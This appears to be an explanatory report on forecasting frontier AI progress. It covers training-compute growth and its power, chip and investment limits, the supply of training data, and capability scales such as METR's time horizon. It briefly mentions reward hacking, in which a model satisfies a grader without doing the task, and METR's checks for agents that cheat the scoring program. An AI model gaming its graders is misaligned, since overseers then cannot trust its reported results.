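The table starts from Astra's training compute and multiplies it by 4 each year. In the right-hand column, training runs stop getting longer after 2027 and no other source of growth makes up for it, so growth falls to 4/1.4, or 2.86x a year.

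| September | 4x a year throughout (FLOP) | Run length fixed after 2027 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 9.4 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| 2029 | 6.0 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | 2.4 × 10^29 | 8.8 × 10^28 |

Losing three years of growth in run length reduces the 2030 figure by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. At the slower rate, developers would reach 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP about a year later.

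The growth rate makes a larger difference. With no limit on run length, growth of 3x a year gives 7.6 × 10^28 in 2030 and 5x gives 5.9 × 10^29. If the true figure for Astra is three times the estimate, every later figure in the table should also be three times higher.

Developers would have to add chips 1.4 times faster than before to make up for the limit. A trend line cannot show whether they could get the power and money to do so.

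### What could stop the trend

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. For each resource that training requires, it projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much one developer could use for a single run, and converted that amount into FLOP. The lowest of these FLOP figures is the estimated maximum for a training run in 2030.

**Power.** The researchers estimated that a 2030 training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would draw about 6 gigawatts (GW), roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's. An H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw up to 1,700 watts, so Llama's 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but the researchers expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes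 reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.

They then estimated the supply. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of this and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have 8 GW. Because each step was uncertain, the researchers gave a range of 2 to 45 GW. An 8 GW run would have to be spread over several sites, since they expected a single campus to have only 1 to 5 GW.

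**Chips.** A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need the computing power of almost 20 million H100 chips. The researchers expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors. They assumed that one developer would get 10% to 40% of the chips and use about 80% of its share for training. Their median estimate for the largest run was 100 million H100-equivalents, five times what a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need, but the range was 20 million to 400 million.

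**Latency.** Training consists of many updates to the model, and each must finish before the next begins. If data centres across the United States share a run, signals on a long fibre-optic loop might add 110 milliseconds to each update. That allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per update, the model could process 1.4 × 10^16 tokens. If the model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, a common rule for efficient training, 6 × N × D comes to about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays inside the data centres also matter, because a larger model takes more sequential steps to process each batch of text. The researchers estimated that these would limit runs to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

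| Resource | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power was the tightest limit. For a training run spread across several sites, the range of estimates under this limit has a midpoint of 2 × 10^29 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, which is lower than the midpoints for the other resources. Growth of 4x a year would lead to runs of about that size, so the researchers concluded that the trend could probably continue. At the low end of the power range, however, the largest possible run would be ten times smaller.

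The researchers based the power figures on what utilities and analysts expected, so a determined developer might get more power than that. They estimated that even if developers paid for all the new power plants themselves, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years. Connecting them to the grid takes longer. New plants were waiting about five years for a connection, and transmission lines typically take ten years to complete.

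### Evidence from 2026

Chip production has grown quickly enough so far. The computing power sold grows 2.5x a year. If better chips account for about 1.35x of that, the number of chips is growing about 85% a year, towards the top of the range in the 2024 study.

But 2.5x a year is slower than the 4x a year at which the largest training runs have grown. If the largest run kept the same length and the same share of the world's new chips, it would reach only 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030. For it to keep growing 4x a year without getting longer, its share would have to rise 1.6x a year. The share has room to rise, because even the largest runs use few of the world's chips. Astra's 100,000 chips had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips that Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone had eight times as much.

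Data centres are also keeping up. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, it could perform 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than the 2027 run in the projection needs. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, includes a forecast that no site will be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028 and could perform 1.3 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, between the two projections for 2028.

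The outlook for power is less certain. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. The low end assumes that power draw keeps growing at its past rate of 2.2x a year. The high end assumes growth of 2.9x a year, which could happen if developers respond to the limit on run length by using more chips. They did not examine whether anyone could supply that much power to a single run, but they found that the United States could plausibly have more than 50 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the earlier study.

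Developers are also avoiding the wait for grid connections by building their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, almost twice the capacity the 2024 study forecast for all American data centres by 2030. Companies will probably not build all of it, but even a fraction would raise the limit considerably.

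Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Chip performance per dollar is rising about 1.5x a year, so Anthropic's total compute is growing about 6x a year and OpenAI's about 4.5x. Both companies can therefore enlarge their training runs 4x a year without giving training a larger share of their compute.

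### Dividing up the world's compute

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, started from the world's total stock of AI compute. He wrote the forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. He expected the stock to grow about 2.25x a year, with better chips contributing 1.35x and greater production 1.65x. It would rise from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This was cautious compared with past growth, which Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put at about 3.3x a year since 2022.

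Dean then divided the stock among companies. He expected the leading developer's share to grow 1.5x a year, which would make its compute grow 2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4x a year. He took OpenAI as the leader and forecast that its share would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. Steady growth between those figures would have put its share at about 8% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for that date is 10% to 15%, so compute seems to have concentrated faster than he expected.

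The last step was to divide the leading company's compute among uses. For 2027, Dean gave 35% to research experiments, 20% to generating training data and about 20% to training runs. If the company had 20 million H100-equivalents and used 20% of them for a single run, those chips would perform 2.5 × 10^28 operations in six months at 40% utilization. That is more than either projection for September 2028, although a real company would probably divide its training compute among several runs. Dean considered his figures for chip production and company shares fairly well informed, but warned that the division among uses depends much more on the scenario's rapid progress.

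In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning used a similar method to predict how many models would exceed certain amounts of compute. Governments need such counts because some laws, including the EU AI Act, impose extra duties on models above a threshold. The calculation has five steps:

1. Project the compute used for all AI work. The median growth rate is 4.1x a year.
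2. Assign part of it to training models for release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Choose the size of the largest run, mostly between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.
4. Divide the training compute by model size. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of the total, and those in the next factor of ten for about 9%.
5. Draw models at random from each size group until the group's compute runs out, and count those above the threshold.

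They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different random values. The third step strongly affects how many models can be as large as the largest one. If the largest run uses half of the year's training compute, at most two models can be that large, but if it uses 5%, there could be twenty.

The table gives their median for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

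| Training compute above | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

The method reproduced past counts well. Every actual count for 2020 to 2023 fell within the 90% interval, but Kumar and Manning had used data from those years to build the model. They had not used 2024 data in the same way, and the median for that year was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with an actual count of 24. However, they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value. Epoch AI extrapolated from its own data and expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models, so they would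 share any errors in it. The list also omits many smaller models, which makes the counts for low thresholds too low.

The forecast's growth rate of 4.1x a year may be too high. It is a weighted average of 6.3x, the historical growth in total training compute, and 3.4x, from Dean's work, with three times the weight on Dean's figure. The calculation uses 3.4x as the growth in compute for all AI work, but in Dean's published forecast that rate applies to the leading company, and the world's stock grows only 2.25x a year. Using 2.25x with the same weights would lower the average to 3.3x. After four years, total compute would be about 2.6 times smaller, and fewer models would pass the higher thresholds.

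The split of compute between training and other uses is also uncertain. Kumar and Manning note that in another Epoch AI model, training uses 90% of compute in 2024 and 70% in 2028, more than twice their own figures.

### Undisclosed runs

About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models. The seven largest known training runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic isn't on that list despite spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, so the largest training run may be one that has no estimate.

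When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, researchers can sometimes estimate it from the model's test scores. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for any that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have used that much. This method tends to overestimate the compute of efficient models, because a developer with better algorithms can get the same score from a smaller run. Using these estimates as evidence of how compute affects capability is also circular, because they were inferred from capability.

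### Compute moving to other uses

The formula 6 × N × D works best for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task. Each token takes about 2 × N operations to write and up to 6 × N more if the developer trains on it. Outsiders rarely know how many tokens the model wrote. Epoch AI tries to include later training in its totals. A forecaster who applies the formula only to the pretraining data will underestimate training compute, and the error will grow as developers do more reinforcement learning.

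Developers also need compute for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI and EPRI found that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments can be a better use of compute than a larger run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it much better than smaller rivals.

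A one-time shift of this kind has a limited effect. If training's share of compute fell from a third to the fifth that Dean expected, training runs would be 40% smaller than otherwise. Growth of 4x a year would make up for that in about four months. But if the share kept falling every year, training compute would grow more slowly. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that users' demand was outpacing supply, and the share could keep falling if that continues.

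### Investment that may stop

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated how large a training run developers could carry out, but did not determine whether they would pay for it. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require them to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Dean forecasts that yearly global spending on AI data centres will rise from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027. Investors will keep paying only if they expect enough revenue in return.

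If spending per run stopped growing after 2028, training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.5x a year. Starting from the lower projection of 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, the largest run would reach about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030. That is a quarter of the projection with run length fixed and spending still rising, and a tenth of what growth of 4x a year would give. The interval around the historical growth rate does not include this outcome, so a forecaster who thinks spending is fairly likely to stop growing should extend the low end of her interval to cover it.

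## Forecasting the supply of training data

In Epoch AI's 2024 study, training data was the least certain of the limits on training runs, with the top of its range for 2030 about 3,000 times the bottom. To assess whether data will limit AI progress, forecasters estimate how much usable text exists (the stock) and how much the largest training runs will need each year (the demand), then look for the year when demand reaches the stock.

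### Estimating the stock

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate of the total stock of text in *Will we run out of data?* They used five methods, including estimates from the number of internet users and from the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their combined range was 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words.

Developers preferred to train on high-quality text, so the researchers estimated the stock of it separately. They counted the words in digitized books, scientific papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset, and arrived at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. This stock was growing 4% to 5% a year, while training datasets were growing by more than 50%. They expected developers to use up the high-quality text before 2026, and the rest between 2030 and 2050.

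They revised the paper in 2024 and reached a much larger figure for usable text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is about 0.8 English words. Two findings by other researchers explain most of the change:

- Carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and papers do. This made the high-quality stock about 5 times larger.
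- Developers can train on the same text several times with little loss. This multiplied the effective stock by another 2 to 5.

The 2022 estimate was about 10 trillion tokens, so these factors raise it to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion, a little below the published central figure of 300 trillion. A calculation from the size of the whole web also makes the published figure look reasonable. Search engines index about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. If repeating text in training multiplies the usable part by 2 to 5, filters must keep between 12% and 30% of the text to leave an effective 300 trillion. The filters used to build FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages, kept about 15%.

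The revised median date for using up the stock was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

The first estimate proved too low. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 2022 central estimate for all high-quality text. The revised estimate is harder to check because the developers of many leading models do not publish the size of their datasets.

### Estimating demand

For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. A 2022 study by DeepMind found that the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter. With N = D/20, the formula for training compute becomes

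C = 6ND = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

D = √(C/0.3)

A training run of 10^27 FLOP, slightly larger than GPT-6 Astra's, needs √(3.3 × 10^27) ≈ 58 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the central estimate of the stock. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, needs about 820 trillion tokens. That is 2.7 times the central estimate but below the top of the interval.

By this measure, some well-known claims that data has run out are premature. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI training has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the world has reached "peak data". Musk and Sutskever may have meant the smaller amount of text that developers can easily collect.

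Compute rises with the square of the data, so demand for text doubles when compute quadruples. If compute grows 4x a year, finding twice as much text delays the shortage by one year. The interval for the stock of text spans a factor of ten, so the date of the shortage varies by only 3.3 years across it.

### Training on more or less text than the rule advises

Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often "overtrain" them, using more tokens per parameter than the standard ratio. With the same compute, training at k times the standard ratio takes √k times as much text. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 37 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the standard ratio, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about ten times the ratio. Epoch AI modelled developers' costs and revenues and found that a ratio of up to 100 times the standard one could be the most profitable. It expected the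 stock of text to last until 2027 at 5 times the ratio, but only until 2025 at 100 times.

The table recalculates the dates from Astra's training compute of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026, growing 4x a year.

| Effective stock (tokens) | Largest run at 20 tokens per parameter | Date reached | Largest run at 100 tokens per parameter | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP | mid-2027 | 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP | already passed |
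| 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | early 2029 | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP | end of 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | 3.0 × 10^29 FLOP | late 2030 | 6.0 × 10^28 FLOP | late 2029 |

The central date at the standard ratio is later than Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 2028, mainly because they expected a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP that year. If training compute grew 4x a year from Astra, runs would not reach that size until mid-2029.

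The table also treats all training compute as pretraining. If half of it went to reinforcement learning instead, every date would be six months later.

Developers who run short of text can also train larger models on the text they have. Epoch AI calculated that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equivalent to up to about two more orders of magnitude of normal scaling. After that, a larger model would hardly help, because the scaling-law term that depends on model size (N) keeps shrinking while the term that depends on dataset size (D) stays constant.

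### Repeating the same text

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes an allowance for repetition, so it is too high if repetition works less well than the researchers assumed. They relied on a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes that study as finding that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as using new text, that useful gains continue until about the 16th pass, and that any gains end at about the 40th.

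Newer experiments are less encouraging. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. Repeating the data reduced the models' error on new text at first, but after enough passes the error rose because the models overfitted, meaning that they fitted the training text too closely. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain that the 2023 formula cannot produce this rise because it assumes that each further pass adds less than the one before, so the effective amount of data approaches a ceiling but never falls.

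The height of that ceiling matters most for a forecast. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured it by training models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on different amounts of new and repeated text. They write the most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the original text, as

R* = K × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

where K is a fitted constant. Both exponents are negative, so repetition adds less as models grow and as the amount of text per parameter rises. Extrapolating, the researchers find that four passes are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters at the standard ratio, and that larger models should use fewer.

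A compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters. For that size the formula gives R* ≈ 0.06, so repeating the text any number of times would help at most as much as adding 6% more text. This extrapolates the formula to models 25,000 times larger than any in the experiment, and Qin and colleagues tested it only over a 20-fold range. But if it is even roughly right, forecasters should remove the factor of 2 to 5 for repetition. Dividing 300 trillion by that factor leaves an effective stock of 60 trillion to 150 trillion tokens, which demand would reach between late 2026 and early 2028 at the standard ratio.

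Developers may still repeat text even when the returns are poor. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, finds that as new data becomes more expensive, the cheapest way to reach a given result shifts towards making more passes over smaller datasets.

### Text written by models

AI systems could produce enough text to remove the limit on the quantity of training data. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 46 trillion tokens a year. How much a model learns from such text is harder to determine. When researchers repeatedly train models on other models' output, the text the new models produce can become more uniform and less realistic, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing human text into the training data reduces this problem.

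Having a model rewrite existing web pages seems to help. Qin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues in which a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made training 5 to 10 times faster. This shows that a model can reach a given error with less training, but not how much lower the error can go once new text has run out. In Qin and colleagues' own experiments, rewriting text worked better than repeating it for small models with little data, but their extrapolation suggests that rewriting stops working for models above 7 billion parameters with at least four times the standard amount of text. They used a model of only 1.7 billion parameters to do the rewriting, and a stronger one might help more.

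Generating synthetic data also takes compute. Epoch AI considered a developer who wants to train a model with ten times the compute of the best existing one. The existing model can produce better text if it reasons step by step, which takes about ten times as much compute per answer. Generating the dataset this way would take about as much compute as training on it. This doubles the total compute needed, which would delay the developer by six months if training compute grows 4x a year. Epoch AI called the estimate speculative because nobody had shown that the method worked for pretraining at that scale.

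### Images, video and private text

The internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. To include these in the stock of training data, a forecaster has to decide how many text tokens each should count as. Epoch AI used 22 tokens per image or second of video, which adds about 400 trillion tokens and roughly doubles the supply. Chameleon-34B, a model from that time, divided each image into 1,024 tokens. At that rate, the same images and video would count as 20,000 trillion tokens. This choice is a large part of why the study's range for data was so wide. The higher figure probably overstates the supply, because dividing an image into more tokens does not add information.

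It is also unclear how much training on images improves a model's abilities in other areas. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* says it is uncertain whether developers will find large-scale training on images and video worthwhile. It still concludes that data as a whole will not run out by 2030, though human-written text might.

Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens that search engines cannot reach. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using all of it would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use it all, because the text is of lower quality, competing companies control it, and training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy.

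Licensing deals bring in much less text, but some of it is unusually good. OpenAI has agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic and other publishers. AI developers now also want records of people working. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, has been trying to buy the code, chat logs, emails and meeting records of start-ups that closed or were sold, according to the Chinese news report *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (新浪, 2026). Offers reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

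Paying people to write ordinary text would be far too expensive. Ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Tasks that a computer can check

The stock-and-demand method assumes that developers improve models by training them on more text. Reinforcement learning instead needs tasks whose answers can be scored reliably. Developers package these tasks as environments, such as a copy of an office program in which the model must complete a report and a grader checks the result. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major capability gains of late 2025 to more compute for reinforcement learning.

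A small number of tasks can use a lot of compute. To train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost for a harder task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. At that rate, 420,000 tasks would use $1 billion of compute and produce 67 trillion tokens, more than a compute-optimal pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP needs. Mechanize sells such tasks and benefits if developers think expensive ones are worth buying, but the arithmetic is still useful.

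The limit is therefore how quickly and cheaply people can make good tasks. Recruiters advertise a rate of $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Six hours of work at that rate costs as much as the compute in Mechanize's example.

Quality is difficult to maintain as production grows. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at developers and their suppliers. A main concern was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Even well-known tasks can have bad graders. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data industry, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and that a check of 138 of the problems found serious faults in 59.4%. The article also reports that developers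 now test whether purchased data improves their models, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

Developers' spending gives a rough sign of whether data limits progress more than compute does. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that developers spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Developers still spend more on compute. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Anthropic now spends nearly ten times that on computing every quarter. The comparison is reassuring only if money can buy more good tasks. If there are too few people who can write them, or too few subjects where answers are easy to check, spending on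 data could stay low even while a lack of data slowed progress.

Checkable tasks are common in mathematics and programming but much scarcer in work such as management or long research projects, where a good result may take months to recognize. A shortage of data is therefore likely to limit some capabilities much earlier than others, which a single date for running out of data cannot show.

### Data in models of AI timelines

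Most timing models have no separate term for data, because their figure for algorithmic progress already includes past gains from better data. The AI Futures Project's model implicitly assumes that progress in data will stay proportional to algorithmic progress. In the group's August 2026 update, Eli Lifland guessed that modelling data would lengthen his timelines a bit, at least if developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data.

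A forecaster can estimate how much progress would slow if data stopped improving. Suppose compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x, as in the earlier example, and better data accounts for half of the algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale. Without the data gains, algorithms would improve by √3, or 1.7x, and effective compute would grow 6.9x a year instead of 12x. A milestone that needs 1,000 times more effective compute would then take 3.6 years instead of 2.8. The delay would be longer if a shortage of text also made each extra unit of compute less useful.

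Forecasters who add a separate bonus for synthetic data to the historical rate of algorithmic progress count part of the benefit twice, because developers have used synthetic data for several years and the rate already includes some of its effect. Villalobos and colleagues thought that improvements in data efficiency might make up for the shortage of text, but they did not know what share of algorithmic progress came from using less data.

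## Forecasting capabilities from trends

Forecasts of compute and data do not show when a model could do a dangerous task. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a measure of capability with a past trend to extend.

### Why single benchmarks fill up

A benchmark score cannot fall much below the level expected from guessing or rise above 100%. As models improve, scores usually follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while almost every question is too hard, rise quickly through the middle, and flatten when few questions are left to solve.

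Suppose five models, each better than the last by the same amount, score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Extending a straight line through the first two scores gives a forecast of 22% for the third model, less than half its actual score. Extending a line through the third and fourth scores gives a forecast of 126% for the fifth, which is impossible.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports how OpenAI's model scored on 37 benchmarks when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 had saturated four.

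When AIs score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, but a score of 40% on the new test has no obvious relation to a 95% on the old one. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2035, because no existing benchmark is hard enough to challenge them. Forecasters therefore prefer scales that have no maximum score and that connect easy tests to hard ones.

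### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It uses item-response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams. The basic formula is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. σ produces the S-curve, so θ can keep rising steadily while the score flattens.

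Researchers infer θ, a and b from a table of scores by having a computer search for the values that best reproduce it. The table can have gaps, provided that enough models have scores on both the older and the newer tests to link them.

In this formula, multiplying every θ and b by ten and dividing every a by ten gives the same predictions, so researchers have to fix the scale by convention. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for a mathematics index meant to be comparable with ECI.

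Take an easier benchmark with difficulty 140 and a harder one with difficulty 170, and let a be 0.1 for both. The formula gives these scores:

| Ability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 2% |
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 170 | 95% | 50% |
| 179 | 98% | 71% |

Between the last two rows, ability rises by nine points. This raises the score on the harder benchmark by 21 percentage points but on the easier one by only three, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. The ability scale has no ceiling, but estimates of θ become very uncertain if every available test is easy for the best models.

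The index also has no natural meaning. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that ECI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to anything outside the tests, but that this makes it harder to interpret. A forecaster cannot tell from an ECI of 170 what job the model could do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that nobody has shown that one point on any capability scale always stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on the Celsius scale. If the points are not equal in size, a trend that bends upwards on one scale could be straight on another.

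Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI, which METR used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half. Because each index has its own tests and conventions, a forecaster should check that AECI and ECI units match before putting their scores on the same chart.

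### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a scale with a more concrete unit, measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

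The version that METR used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, works as follows:

1. METR assembles 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks against the clock, typically four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure.
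3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Staff check for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the horizon.
6. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

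The curve in the fourth step is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.6, an illustrative value, that factor is 5. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. It would have a 92% chance on a one-hour task and a 12% chance on a task that takes a working month.

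A model with a 16-hour horizon has, on average, an even chance of completing tasks that take people 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the model's own working time is usually much shorter. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurement, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

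The human completion times also come from people new to the project. An employee who knows the code could often finish much sooner, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the doubling time for several periods. The last column gives the newer doubling times as growth per year.

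| Models released | Earlier suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The estimate for 2023 onwards has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The first row still uses results from the earlier suite for the oldest models. Adding tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line since 2023 steeper. The choice of tasks and starting year therefore considerably changes the estimated pace. *METR Time Horizons* uses 3.5 months, or about 105 days, as a summary of the recent pace.

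To extrapolate, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and the target and multiplies by the doubling time. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, which is about 12 months if the doubling time is 105 days and about 24 months if it is seven months.

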